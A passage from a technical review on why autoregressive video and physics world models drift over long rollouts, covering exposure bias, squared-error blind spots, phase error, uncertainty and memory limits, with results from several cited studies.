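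The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. For a few hundred tokens, the worst case, T²e, is a few hundred times Te, but the totals that Arora and colleagues report for these three methods are only 1.25 to 1.61 times Te. They measured longer texts and found the most accumulation with a method that tends to produce repetitive loops, whereas He and colleagues mainly used random sampling on shorter texts. The stand-in expert is also a weak point in the reply, because it was trained only on real text and may score strange text inaccurately. Exposure bias looks real but modest in these experiments.

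The problem is likely to be worse in video than in text. Generated text uses the same tokens as the training text, and even after a poor choice of token, the sentence may still resemble those in the training data. A generated frame can contain smears, warped shapes or colour shifts that are absent from the training data.

### The same test on video

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Residual Prediction*, ran a test on video much like the one He and colleagues ran on text. Their baseline is a 2-billion-parameter model that generates five-second clips from a text description, with no actions as input. It was trained with teacher forcing on about 4 million clips and generates each clip in chunks of about a quarter of a second.

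For each of 1,000 real clips, the model generated every chunk twice, once after the real preceding frames and once after its own. An image-rating network scored each generated frame from 0 (bad) to 1 (excellent). With real history, the average score was 0.824 in the first chunk and 0.822 in the twentieth. In a rollout, where the model continued from its own frames, the average had fallen to 0.592 by the twentieth chunk. Averaged over the clip, the rollout scored 0.138 lower than generation from real history, with a standard error of 0.003.

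This score measures image quality, not squared error. The network rates each frame separately, without comparing it with the recording, so a sharp picture of the wrong event can score well. The score therefore misses errors of motion, but it also means that the gap cannot be explained by rollouts that depart from the recording to show a different, equally plausible future. Those rollouts are not penalized if their frames still look good. The sampling procedure was also the same in both conditions, so a fault in the sampler could produce the gap only through its effects on the history.

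Zheng, Liu and colleagues then deliberately damaged the real history. They changed the brightness, contrast or saturation of past frames or warped their shapes, applying each of five kinds of damage to each frame with a probability of 0.3. This lowered the quality of the newly generated chunk by 0.089 on average, so flawed history harms the output even when none of the flaws came from the model. The drop is about two thirds of the rollout gap, but that ratio depends on how severe the researchers chose to make the damage.

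These measurements are stronger evidence than the ones from text, because the loss is large and grows along the clip. However, they do not show that training on real histories is the cause. Even an ideal predictor might continue a smeared video with more smears, because a smeared video would probably stay smeared. Testing whether training on real histories is the cause requires changing how the model is trained.

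### Relying on history for what the input already contains

Zheng, Liu and colleagues suspect that teacher forcing makes models depend on history more than the task requires. When a diffusion model denoises a chunk, it has the noisy chunk, the text description and the past frames. Some information about the clean chunk can come from any of these. For example, the colour of a wall may still be recognisable under moderate noise and is also clearly visible in the previous frame. Other information, such as the direction a ball was moving, may be available only from the past frames.

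They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let x be the clean chunk, c the noisy chunk, y the text and H the history. Then

I(x; c, H, y) = I(x; c, y) + I(x; H | c, y)

The first term on the right is the information available from the noisy chunk and the text alone, and the second is the information that only the history adds. During training the history is always clean, so copying the wall's colour from it gives a lower loss than inferring the colour from the noisy chunk. In a rollout the previous frame may be slightly too dark, and a model that copies its colour makes the next frame too dark as well.

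Their remedy, Conditional Residual Prediction, runs the same network twice on each chunk. In one pass the past frames are masked out, and the network predicts the clean chunk from the noisy chunk and the text alone. In the other pass it also receives the past frames, but it predicts only a correction to add to the earlier result. The two losses are

‖x_free − x‖² and ‖x_free + x_corr − x‖²

where x_free is the prediction without history and x_corr is the correction. When training computes the second loss, it treats x_free as a fixed number. The correction therefore cannot lower its own loss by changing x_free, which has to be as good as possible without history. The correction pass also receives the internal features of the history-free pass, though nothing flows the other way.

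The method needs a network that predicts the clean frame (x0-prediction) instead of the direction from noise to frame, so the researchers made that change first and tested it separately. They scored the models on VBench, which combines automatic ratings of visual quality and agreement with the text on a scale up to 100. For reference, they trained a bidirectional model, which generates all the frames of a clip together and so has no rollout in which errors could accumulate.

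| Model | VBench total | Quality lost in rollout | Quality lost with damaged history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced baseline | 71.14 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
| + x0-prediction | 72.41 | – | – |
| + Conditional Residual Prediction | 77.09 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| + separate encoding of each frame | 77.48 | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Bidirectional reference | 77.28 | – | – |

The method alone closed 4.68 points of the 6.14-point gap between the baseline and the bidirectional model. Together with x0-prediction, it halved the quality lost in a rollout and removed more than three quarters of the harm from damaged history.

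All of these models trained only on real histories, so if the lack of generated frames in training were enough to explain drift, a change that left the histories as they were should not have helped so much. The results fit a weaker version of the view, in which teacher forcing encourages a dangerous dependence on clean history and training on generated frames is one of several ways to reduce it. They also fit the arithmetic of error growth. The test with damaged history roughly measures how strongly flaws in the input affect the output, and the models that lost less quality on it also lost less in rollouts. Park and colleagues found with the Lorenz system that merely showing a model unusual inputs may not be enough.

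Part of the drift came from how the baseline encodes and decodes video, not from its predictor. Its encoder compresses groups of frames, and its decoder reconstructs later frames partly from earlier latents. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues added noise to a single early latent and decoded the clip without running the predictor, the damage still reached the last frame. Encoding each frame separately stopped this spread and reduced the loss of quality in rollouts from 0.066 to 0.039. The tests all covered five seconds, so they don't show whether the improvement lasts for the minutes or hours that an interactive game requires.

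A developer who compared only training losses could easily miss the better model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained a variant that kept both passes but had the pass with history predict the whole chunk instead of a correction. The variant was better at one-step prediction, with a final loss on chunks with real history of 0.0790, about 3% lower than the full method's 0.0818. But on VBench, where each model had to continue from its own frames, the variant scored 72.63 and the full method scored 77.09.

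## The view that squared error overlooks the mistakes that grow

The variant that Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested had a lower one-step loss than their full method but made worse videos, although both were trained only on real histories. One explanation for such reversals is that squared error counts a mistake by its size in the next frame, so training does little to remove a mistake that is tiny there, even if later steps will enlarge it.

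Errors of equal size have the same one-step loss, but they can grow or shrink over later steps depending on their direction. A small error δ in one predicted frame has a one-step loss of ‖δ‖², but the squared error it causes k steps later is about ‖Jδ‖², where J is the combined Jacobian of those steps.

### A missing ball and a slightly bright frame

Suppose a frame has 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all, with brightness from 0 to 1. A ball of brightness 0.9 covers 20 pixels of a pitch of brightness 0.1. One model predicts the frame perfectly except that it leaves out the ball. Its error is 0.8 at 20 pixels and zero elsewhere, so

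MSE = 20 × 0.8² / 65,536 ≈ 0.000195

Another model draws the ball in the right place but makes every pixel too bright by 0.014, or 3.6 levels out of 255. Its MSE is also 0.000195, so both frames have a PSNR of 37.1 decibels. If a model like the one Huang and colleagues tested on robot video lost such a ball, its average PSNR of 24.36 decibels would fall by only about 0.2.

Squared error even penalises drawing the ball slightly out of place more than leaving it out. If the model leaves the ball out, the 20 pixels where it should be are wrong. If the model draws the ball more than its own width away from the right position, the 20 pixels where it drew the ball are wrong too, which doubles the MSE.

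The match continues normally if the brightness error stays the same or fades, but nobody can score if the ball is missing. The model may recover the ball from older frames in its history, though in MIRA, for example, those frames leave the context window after two seconds. The MSE may stay at 0.000195 long after that, until a goal or a player's reaction changes the rest of the picture.

The brightness error could also be the worse of the two. Suppose a model adds 0.0005 to the brightness of every frame, an eighth of one level, and nothing removes it. The one-step MSE is 0.00000025, far below the typical error of any current model. After 1,000 frames, though, the picture is too bright by half of the full range, so the one-step score does not show which small error will matter.

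### How faint waves spoil strong ones

The clearest controlled study of this problem concerns neural networks that solve physical equations, not video. Lippe, Veeling and colleagues (2023), in *PDE-Refiner*, used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test case that describes how a quantity u varies along a line:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0

Any state of this system is a sum of waves, each with a wavenumber, which is the number of times the wave repeats along the line. The second-derivative term amplifies long waves and the fourth-derivative term damps short ones, so short waves remain faint. The term u ∂u/∂x multiplies waves together. Multiplying waves with wavenumbers 40 and 38, for example, produces waves with wavenumbers 78 and 2. A mistake in a faint, short wave can therefore cause a mistake in a long one.

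Lippe and colleagues trained a network on 2,048 simulated runs to predict the state 0.8 seconds ahead. They then rolled it out on 128 new runs and measured how long the average correlation between its predictions and the true solution stayed above 0.8. With ordinary squared-error training, the correlation stayed above that level for 75.4 seconds, or 94 steps.

They also examined the spectrum of a single prediction, which gives the amplitude of each wave. The main motion lies in wavenumbers 1 to 25, and the true amplitudes fall by several orders of magnitude at higher wavenumbers. The network's absolute error was roughly the same at all wavenumbers. An error of that size is negligible in a strong wave but can exceed the amplitude of a weak one. Training on squared error does little to correct this, because the loss is the sum of the squared errors of the separate waves, and leaving out a wave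 with a thousandth of another's amplitude adds only a millionth as much to the loss as leaving out the stronger wave.

The PDE-Refiner method first predicts the next state in the ordinary way. It then adds random noise to the prediction, has the network estimate that noise, and subtracts the estimate. The noise hides all waves fainter than itself, so the network has to reconstruct them from the previous state, which it also receives. With three refinements, the standard deviation of the noise falls from about 0.08 to 0.006 and then to 0.0004, so the network reconstructs ever fainter waves.

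| Model | One-step MSE, in billionths | Accurate rollout, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error training | 27.0 | 75.4 |
| Same, with two past states as input | 15.0 | 61.7 |
| Same, with four times the parameters | 10.2 | 79.7 |
| Average of five such networks | 5.6 | 79.7 |
| PDE-Refiner, one refinement | 3.1 | 89.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, three refinements | 5.8 | 97.5 |
| PDE-Refiner, eight refinements | 6.2 | 98.3 |

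PDE-Refiner also has a much lower one-step error than the plain network, so comparing their one-step errors would identify the better model. But the average of five networks has almost the same one-step error as PDE-Refiner with three refinements, and its rollouts stay accurate for 18 seconds less. Increasing PDE-Refiner's refinements from one to eight doubles its one-step error but keeps its rollouts accurate for 8.5 seconds longer.

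A test at lower resolution supports their explanation. With only 32 grid points, the data contain few short waves, and PDE-Refiner lasted about as long as the plain network. Its advantage appeared as resolution rose. But better handling of faint waves may not explain the whole gain. The added noise also varies the training data, and PDE-Refiner trained on a tenth of the runs lasted as long as the plain network trained on all of them. On a turbulent two-dimensional flow, where amplitudes are more even across the spectrum, the gain was only 10%.

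### More history, a better score and a shorter rollout

Giving the network two past states instead of one lowered its one-step error by 44% but shortened its accurate rollout by almost 14 seconds. With four past states, the rollout was shorter still, at 56.7 seconds. Lippe and colleagues explain that the difference between two successive states is a good guide to the next change, so the network learns to extrapolate from it. In its simplest form, this means

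next state = 2 × current state − previous state

If the current state contains an error of 0.01 and the previous state is correct, the error is 0.02 in the next state, 0.03 in the one after that, and so on. The models with more history were more accurate for about the first five steps, but then their errors became larger than those of the model with one past state.

This failure comes from the way the network uses its input, not from neglect of faint waves. One state of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation determines all later states, but a single video frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so the result doesn't imply that video models should read only one frame.

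### Detail that is realistic but wrong

Work since *PDE-Refiner* confirms that the spectrum matters, but restoring fine detail does not always help. *PDESpectralRefiner* (Luo, 2025) applied PDE-Refiner to a two-dimensional fluid whose short waves are stronger. Three refinements cut the one-step error by 43%, from 0.00355 to 0.00202, but the rollout error barely changed, from 0.248 to 0.245. The refined predictions had too little energy in their short waves. Luo's version, which treats each frequency separately during refinement, reduced the rollout error to 0.234. With a different type of network that discards the highest frequencies internally, both errors were higher after refinement than with plain squared-error training.

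Refinement also adds randomness, since each refined prediction depends on the noise drawn. In *ReAl*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a random refiner to trained fluid models that predict ten frames at a time. On flow past a controlled cylinder, the refiner reduced the error in the first block of ten frames from 0.0100 to 0.0093 but raised the error in the fifth block from 0.0227 to 0.0243. Rollouts from the same starting state drifted apart when they used different random draws, especially at high frequencies. Further training that rewarded accurate rollouts reduced the fifth-block error to 0.0200.

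The refiner did better on other measurements in the same work. At the fifth block, it reduced the error's energy in the finest fifth of frequencies from 136% to 120% of the true signal's energy. But a prediction with no fine detail would score 100%, so much of the detail was still in the wrong place.

Short waves may also be less special than *PDE-Refiner* suggests. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, trained 29 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. In most of them, the network estimates the state's rate of change and a numerical integrator computes the next state. In these models, the high-frequency error after ten steps was close to the sum of the errors added at each step. The models neglected short waves at every step but did not amplify errors in them more than other errors.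 However, ten steps cover only 0.01 units of time, compared with about 75 in Lippe and colleagues' rollouts. That is too short to show whether errors in short waves later spread to long ones.

Two of the 29 models predicted the next state directly, and they amplified errors about 500 times as fast as the equation's own chaos does. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) also reports that errors grew faster than chaos alone would imply in every network and training setup tested. It attributes much of the accumulated error to the neglect of high frequencies, but Ainslie and colleagues' results suggest that the error growth factor needs separate attention.

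### A clock that runs slightly fast or slow

A model can reproduce every wave at the right strength and still drift because its timing is off. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, Samanta and Behera (2026) studied the regular swirls that form behind a cylinder in a stream. An encoder compressed each snapshot of the flow to four or eight numbers, and a recurrent network trained with teacher forcing predicted the next set.

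In their four main cases, 97% to 98% of the rollout error was phase error, meaning that the predicted oscillation ran slightly ahead of or behind the real one. Its amplitude was within 0.15% of the correct value. For an oscillation A cos(2πft) and a small phase error φ(t), the resulting error is approximately

e(t) ≈ −A φ(t) sin(2πft)

The phase error grew steadily, so the rollout error did too. By the end, the phase error was only 0.003 to 0.005 of a cycle, but that was enough to raise the rollout error about tenfold.

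An error of this kind barely affects the one-step loss. In one of the flows, the network's phase was off by about 0.00003 radians per step. For an oscillation of size 1, this adds at most about a billionth to the squared error, while the network's total one-step squared error was about a millionth. The accumulating error was therefore only about a thousandth of what the loss measured. The rest mostly varied from step to step and did not build up in the same way.

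This explains why one-step error could not help Samanta and Behera choose among their networks. They trained 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached essentially the same one-step error. Error grew 5.7-fold on average from the start of a rollout to its end, with a standard deviation of 4.0, and this drift had a correlation of −0.06 with one-step error. Adding noise to the inputs during training did not remove the drift.

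A simple correction worked better. They compared the first 150 steps of each rollout with the real flow, estimated how much faster or slower the predicted flow ran, and adjusted the timing of the rest of the prediction to match. Where the drift was clear enough to measure, this removed 74% to 80% of the later error.

These flows are unusually regular, and the result depends on the compression. When the encoder kept 16 numbers instead of four, the steady timing drift disappeared. But phase also matters in irregular systems. *Stabilizing autoregressive forecasts in chaotic systems via multi-rate latent recurrence* (2026) reports that when a model puts the wrong amount of energy into each frequency band, it loses the correct phase and its errors grow faster. This association doesn't show which problem comes first.

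### What drifts in video

Video drift looks different from the gradual loss of fine detail that squared error might lead one to expect. In *FreqForcing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed long videos from Self Forcing, a text-to-video model without action inputs, using the first 81 frames of each video as the reference for the later ones. The broad, slowly varying parts of the picture deteriorated substantially, which appeared as colour drift. Rapid changes over time first increased, causing flicker, then decreased until the video was almost still.

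Their remedy needs no retraining. It corrects only the broad spatial components inside the network, using a calculation that relies less on recent, flawed frames. In two-minute videos, it raised the score for image quality from 61.5 to 69.4 and the score for amount of motion from 27.4 to 65.4. These gains suggest that errors in the broad components caused much of the degradation. Squared error weights these components heavily because they hold most of an image's energy. But like the brightness bias in the ball example, a colour error can be tiny in each frame and still accumulate if it always has the same sign.

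Other work finds problems at both ends of the spectrum, with too much fine detail rather than too little. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation*, decoded the intermediate predictions that a diffusion model makes as it removes noise. Judging by eye, they found colour and exposure errors in the broadest components and excessive sharpening in the finest, while the middle range stayed mostly clean. *LongForcing* (2026) likewise shows oversaturated colours and high-frequency artefacts late in long rollouts.

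For motion, *SAGA* (2026) proposes that these models are unstable to rapid changes over time. It measures acceleration in the latents, which is the next value plus the previous one, minus twice the current one. If a latent flickers between +0.01 and −0.01, its acceleration is 0.04 in size, while a slow drift gives almost none. The formula itself produces that amplification, so it does not show that the model enlarges flicker. *SAGA* also reports that reducing acceleration improved motion quality in several models, and that human preference studies supported this.

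The evidence that squared error causes drift in video is weaker than the evidence from work on physical equations. The video studies describe how long rollouts go wrong, but they do not trace these failures to particular errors in the one-step prediction. They also measure the picture as a whole, so they do not show how often a world model loses a small but important object. *WorldProbe* found that objects and geometry deteriorated more than appearance, which fits the claim but has other possible explanations.

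Most video world models are also diffusion or flow-matching models, whose training covers many noise levels, much like PDE-Refiner's, but that alone may not keep long predictions accurate. In Lippe and colleagues' test, a diffusion model with a common noise schedule stayed accurate for 75.2 seconds, no longer than the plain network. With a schedule that reached much fainter noise, it stayed accurate for 88.9 seconds.

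### Would a different loss solve the problem?

One reply is that developers should compare frames with a perceptual loss such as LPIPS rather than pixel by pixel. LPIPS might penalise a missing ball more heavily than a faint change in brightness. But its weights come from a network trained to recognise images, and they do not depend on how the world model responds to its own mistakes. A colour bias of an eighth of a level, which a viewer cannot see, would probably barely change the LPIPS score.

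A loss on latents also depends on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards the ball, frames with and without it have the same latents, so no loss on those latents can distinguish them. Even if the encoder keeps the important information, a one-step loss on latents may not reveal drift. The 40 networks with the same one-step error but very different drift were trained and scored on latents that captured the flow's main oscillation well.

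Developers can also weight the loss by what matters for a task. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this for a model that generates the images a controller acts on. The method covers one patch of the image at a time, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives the most influential pixels the most weight. If the controller steers by the ball, the ball's 20 pixels would count for far more than the background. But the weights reflect only the controller's current action, not what an error will do later. The method also needs a known controller, while a game model has to work for any player.

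Giving faint components more weight in the loss can shorten the time a rollout stays accurate. Lippe and colleagues tried a loss that weighted all frequencies equally, and this time fell from 75.4 to 71.4 seconds. It fell to 66.9 seconds with more weight on high frequencies, and to 8.7 seconds with still more. The network became less accurate on the strong waves. PDE-Refiner avoids much of this trade-off because it predicts the strong waves first and corrects the faint ones in later passes.

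A loss can also target error growth. Ainslie and colleagues added a term that uses the network's own Jacobian to penalise errors the next step would carry forward. They fitted the error over the first 100 steps to a power of time, tᵃ. A uniformly smaller one-step error would lower the whole curve without changing the exponent. With their loss, the exponent fell from 0.956 to 0.916 for the simplest integrator, and from 0.946 to 0.927 and from 0.998 to 0.965 for the other two. These improvements are modest, and they tested the loss only on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. But unlike Park and colleagues' remedy for the Lorenz system, this loss does not require the true equations, so developers could in principle apply it to video.

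## The view that uncertainty and hidden state defeat even a perfect one-step fit

A better-trained model might avoid exposure bias and the blind spots of squared error, but its rollout error can grow even if it makes the best possible one-step prediction. Wang and colleagues show this in small artificial systems where they can work out that prediction. Some of the growth comes from randomness that nobody could predict, and some from information missing from the model's input.

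### What squared error teaches a model

Suppose the same frame can lead to several different next frames. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by probability, which is called the conditional mean. If m(z) is the mean of the next latent after z, the one-step error of any model f splits into two parts:

R₁(f) = R₁(m) + E ‖f(zₜ) − m(zₜ)‖²

The first part is the spread of the real next latent around its mean, and no amount of training data reduces it. Training can bring the second part to zero.

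The loss doesn't measure the shape of that spread. A value that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a bell curve can have the same mean and variance. A model that outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1 in both cases, but to generate realistic values it would have to sample from a different distribution in each.

### A perfect model whose error grows fivefold

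The simplest of Wang and colleagues' systems is a single number that follows

z′ = 0.9z + ε

where ε is fresh random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best one-step prediction is 0.9z, and its squared error is 1. After two steps the real value is 0.81z + 0.9ε₁ + ε₂, while the rollout gives 0.81z, so the expected squared error is 0.81 + 1 = 1.81. After K steps it is

R_K = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9^(2(K−1)) = (1 − 0.9^(2K)) / (1 − 0.9²)

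For 16 steps this comes to 5.08.

Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficient to 4,096 simulated sequences and got 0.9001. The error was 0.998 at one step and 5.10 at 16 steps. With the exact coefficient of 0.9, the 16-step error was also 5.10. They then trained another model on its own rollouts, using the average error over eight steps as the loss. It learned a coefficient of 0.8930, and its 16-step error was again 5.10 because the one-step fit had no fault for rollout training to correct.

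This model shrinks any error in its input to 0.9 of its size, so the growth does not come from amplified mistakes. After 16 steps, the rollout gives exactly the mean of the values that could follow from the starting point. No other predictor given only the starting point could have a lower expected error, including a model trained to jump 16 steps at once. The error eventually levels off at 5.26, the variance of the process, because by then the starting value is almost no help in predicting the current one. Rising rollout error therefore does not by itself show that a model is compounding its mistakes.

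### Averages that cannot be chained

In that example, applying the one-step mean repeatedly gives the correct mean at every horizon. This works because the rule is a straight line. It can fail when the rule is curved, as in

z′ = z² + ε

with the same kind of noise. The best one-step prediction is z². Starting from 0, it gives 0 after one step and 0 again after two. The real process is at ε₁ after one step and at ε₁² + ε₂ after two. Since a square is never negative, ε₁² does not average out to 0. Its mean is 1, so the true two-step mean is 1.

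The rollout's prediction of 0 has an expected squared error of 4 at the second step, while the correct mean has an error of 3. In this example, a loss on two-step rollouts would detect the problem, but a one-step loss cannot, because z² is exactly the correct one-step prediction. A model that drew a random ε at each step would also produce the correct two-step mean when averaged over many rollouts.

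The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a 1994 result by Lin and Granger that repeated one-step forecasts from nonlinear models stay biased even with unlimited data. Many forecasters therefore train a separate model for each forecast horizon.

Predicting a later step directly is not always more accurate than applying a one-step model repeatedly. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) divide multi-step error into noise that no model can remove, error from the limits of what a given type of model can represent, and variance from limited training data. Applying a nonlinear network twice computes a more complex function than applying it once, which can reduce the second kind of error. They compared the two approaches on a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings, using very small networks to predict two steps ahead.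 The repeated one-step model had lower average error, but its results varied more between training runs.

Some developers have begun to train models to make consistent predictions across time horizons. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a latent world model that predicts a probability distribution. Its training compares the distribution predicted directly for a later time with the one obtained by chaining one-step predictions.

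### A hidden direction of motion

Wang and colleagues' remaining example of a failed rollout has little randomness. A point moves around a circle by 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, per step. The model receives only the point's horizontal position, with slight noise. One observation doesn't show whether the point is on the upper half of the circle and moving left, or on the lower half and moving right.

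They trained one network on the current position alone and two on the last eight positions. One of the eight-position networks used a one-step loss and the other a loss on eight-step rollouts.

| Network | Error at 1 step | At 4 steps | At 8 steps | At 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position, one-step loss | 0.165 | 1.670 | 2.268 | 0.778 |
| Eight positions, one-step loss | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
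| Eight positions, rollout loss | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

The longer history reduced the 16-step error from 0.778 to 0.056 without changing the loss. Adding rollout training made little further difference. The comparison at 16 steps makes the one-position network look better than it is, because a full turn takes 15.7 steps and the point is almost back where it started.

At eight steps, the one-position network has more than twice the squared error of a rule that always predicts 0. If both directions are equally likely, the best one-step guess is to multiply the position by the cosine of 0.4, which is 0.92. Repeating this eight times leaves about half the starting value, while the real point has made about half a turn. For a point that starts at 1, the rollout gives 0.52 and the true position is about −1, a squared error of 2.3.

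A single position is enough to predict far better at this horizon. A model trained to predict eight steps ahead directly could reverse the sign of the position, with an error of about 0.03. The larger error comes from chaining a guess that was reasonable for one step.

The one-step score reveals this fault, since the error is 18 times lower with eight positions. It is less likely to reveal such a fault when the hidden information seldom affects the next frame, as with a room behind the player in a game.

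### Blurred frames and different futures

A video model that outputs the conditional mean produces blur. Suppose the ball from the earlier example is equally likely to go left or right. It covers 20 pixels at brightness 0.9 on a pitch of brightness 0.1, so the mean frame contains two faint balls of brightness 0.5. This frame differs from the real one by 0.4 at 40 pixels, for a total squared error of 40 × 0.4² = 6.4.

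A model that samples one of the two futures draws a normal ball. Half the time it picks the correct side and has no error. The other half, 40 pixels are each wrong by 0.8, for a total squared error of 25.6, so the average squared error is 12.8.

The perfect sampler's expected squared error is always exactly twice that of the perfect mean. Its sample and the recording are independent draws from the same distribution of futures, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance. The sampler's PSNR is therefore about 3 decibels lower at every horizon, even though only its frames look real. Hu and colleagues avoided PSNR for rollouts for this reason, and a fair test has to allow for harmless departures from the recording.

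The frame with two faint balls also causes trouble at the next step, because it becomes part of the history and no training video contains such a frame. Uncertainty can thus lead to the exposure bias that is blamed on teacher forcing.

*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) includes a test where the possible futures can be listed. A red square and a blue ball move inside a box. Whenever one hits a wall, it either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The researchers can therefore check whether each generated future is possible and whether the model's samples include all the possibilities. Their sampling model, FlowWM, covered the possible futures better than models that always give a single prediction.

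Sampling helps less when the future is nearly certain. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) compares the approaches on planning billiard shots. A model that predicted a single next step did well but trailed one that modelled the full distribution.

A diffusion model can generate something close to an average of the possible next frames or settle on one of them, depending on how many steps it takes to remove the noise. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which trains agents to play Atari games inside a diffusion world model. Like other diffusion models, this one trains on squared error, so if it removes all the noise in one step, the result is close to the conditional mean. With several steps, each partial result narrows the possibilities until the frame settles on one.

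In the game Boxing, the agent controls the white boxer, so the world model receives that boxer's actions as input but has to predict the black boxer's. With one denoising step, the model drew the white boxer sharply but blurred the black boxer, while with several steps it drew both sharply.

Alonso and colleagues also compared agents trained in world models that used three denoising steps per frame with agents trained in models that used one. In Boxing, the agents scored 86.9 with three steps and 41.9 with one. Blur cannot explain all of the results. In Breakout, the score was also lower with one step, at 50.8 compared with 132.5, even though the researchers consider the next frame predictable enough for one step. In Asterix, the score was higher with one step, at 6,687 compared with 3,699. The one-step results come from a single training run per game, so some of these differences may be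 due to chance.

### The memory bottleneck

Sampling prevents blur, but it cannot recover information that has left the model's history. Suppose a wall in a game is equally likely to be red or blue. The player looks at the wall, then at the sky until the wall has dropped out of the history, then at the wall again. The sky gives no clue to the wall's colour. A model trained on squared error would predict purple, and a model that samples would show the wrong colour half the time.

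Training on short clips would not reveal the mistake either. A model that always changed the wall's colour would produce short clips with the same statistics as real ones, because no clip would include both views of the wall. *LongForcing* proves more generally that two video models can match on every window of a given length and still have no long video in common.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, made this loss of information part of a general theory of error. They measure the KL divergence between real and generated videos, which is zero only if the two have the same distribution. Apart from the error in the opening frames, each round of generation adds at most four terms, up to constant factors:

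- The generator starts from pure noise, which only approximates a fully noised video.
- The network's estimate of how to remove noise is imperfect.
- The generator removes noise in a limited number of steps.
- The output may depend on past frames that the model cannot see.

The first three also affect models that generate a whole video at once. The fourth is specific to autoregressive models, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it the memory bottleneck. It equals

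I(output; past | input)

or how much the past reveals about the correct output beyond what the model's input already reveals. For the wall, this is one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units of the theory. It would be zero if the input included a note of the wall's colour.

An upper bound could be too pessimistic, so they also proved a lower bound in a simplified setting. The past, the input and the output are each 0 or 1, and a learner sees pairs of past and input, and pairs of input and output, but never all three together. For some distributions, any method has at least a 50% chance of a KL divergence of I²/2 or more, however much data it has. For the wall, I²/2 is 0.24, while the best model without memory has a divergence of 0.69. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, but it shows that more data cannot remove the problem.

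They tested the theory in DMLab, a maze simulator, and in Minecraft. They gave models a real history, then checked whether the models could reproduce the walls, floor and pictures of places shown earlier. The results for DMLab, with the past frames placed directly before the new ones in the input, were:

| Past frames in the input | Seen up to 16 frames ago | 16 to 48 frames ago | 48 to 112 frames ago |
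|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 44% | 32% | 0% |
| 112 | 48% | 28% | 23% |

Models almost never recalled a place that their history did not cover, as the theory predicts, but they also failed at least half the time on most places that it did cover. The way the network received the history also mattered, since it recalled nothing when given 112 past frames through cross-attention instead.

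Accuracy also fell more over a rollout when the model had more memory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compressed 48 past frames to different sizes and measured how much PSNR fell over a 64-frame rollout in DMLab. From the first 16 frames to the last 16, it fell by 2.36 decibels with the memory compressed to the size of 8 frames, and by 3.76 decibels at the full size of 48 frames. They suggest that a model that uses more information from past frames also takes in more of their errors, much as Lippe and colleagues found when they gave their network extra past states. But the typical pixel error was already about 30% of the full range in the first 16 frames, so much of the later fall may come from rollouts that show a different part of the maze.

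Later work treats memory as a separate problem. In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that identities, layouts and the effects of earlier actions often drop out of the model's history while they still matter. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) describes a compressed memory that needs no retraining. On a test of returning to earlier scenes, this memory raised similarity to the original scene by 32.6% over a model that drops its oldest frames. The systems tested in *MBench* (2026) still had trouble with spatial layouts and changes that happen out of view.

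### Why this does not explain saturated colours

Uncertainty and hidden state explain why a rollout departs from its recording and why a scene changes when the player looks away, but many long videos fail in another way. *Hindsight Forcing* (2026) reports that in one-minute tests, the text-to-video model CausVid turned bright yellow and overexposed after 15 seconds, while Self Forcing developed a dark green and magenta tint after 35 seconds. Uncertainty about what happens next doesn't explain a bright yellow world, because it doesn't make that outcome likely.

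A perfect sampler would not drift towards oversaturated colours, even with a short memory. If it starts from a window of real frames and draws the next frame from the true distribution given that window, the window plus the new frame has the same statistics as a real clip. After the oldest frame drops out, the remaining frames still have the statistics of a real window, provided that those statistics do not change over time. The same holds at every later step. A wall may change colour after it leaves the window, but the thousandth frame is no more likely to be oversaturated than a real one. The bound by Wang, Zhang and colleagues for a single late clip likewise has no memory term and only adds up the errors of the network and the sampling procedure over the steps.

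A perfect predictor of the mean would fail differently. In the first toy system, its output shrinks by a tenth at every step until it reaches the overall average. A video that behaved like this would fade or blur rather than become more vivid.

Colour drift also suggests a systematic fault. *LongForcing* found that the latents of 20 videos shifted in the same direction, whereas chance events in each scene should make different videos drift in different directions. *Helios* (2026) reports that normal videos keep fairly stable colour statistics, while drifting ones look similar at first and then change sharply.

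DIAMOND gives a more controlled comparison of two diffusion methods, DDPM and the newer EDM, by training the same network with each on the same 100,000 frames of Breakout and running it for 1,000 time steps. The picture soon drifted away from anything in the game with DDPM but remained stable with EDM, which drifted less even with one denoising step than DDPM did with ten. Alonso and colleagues attribute EDM's remaining difference from the recordings to the generated games taking a different course, whereas DDPM's colours shifted.

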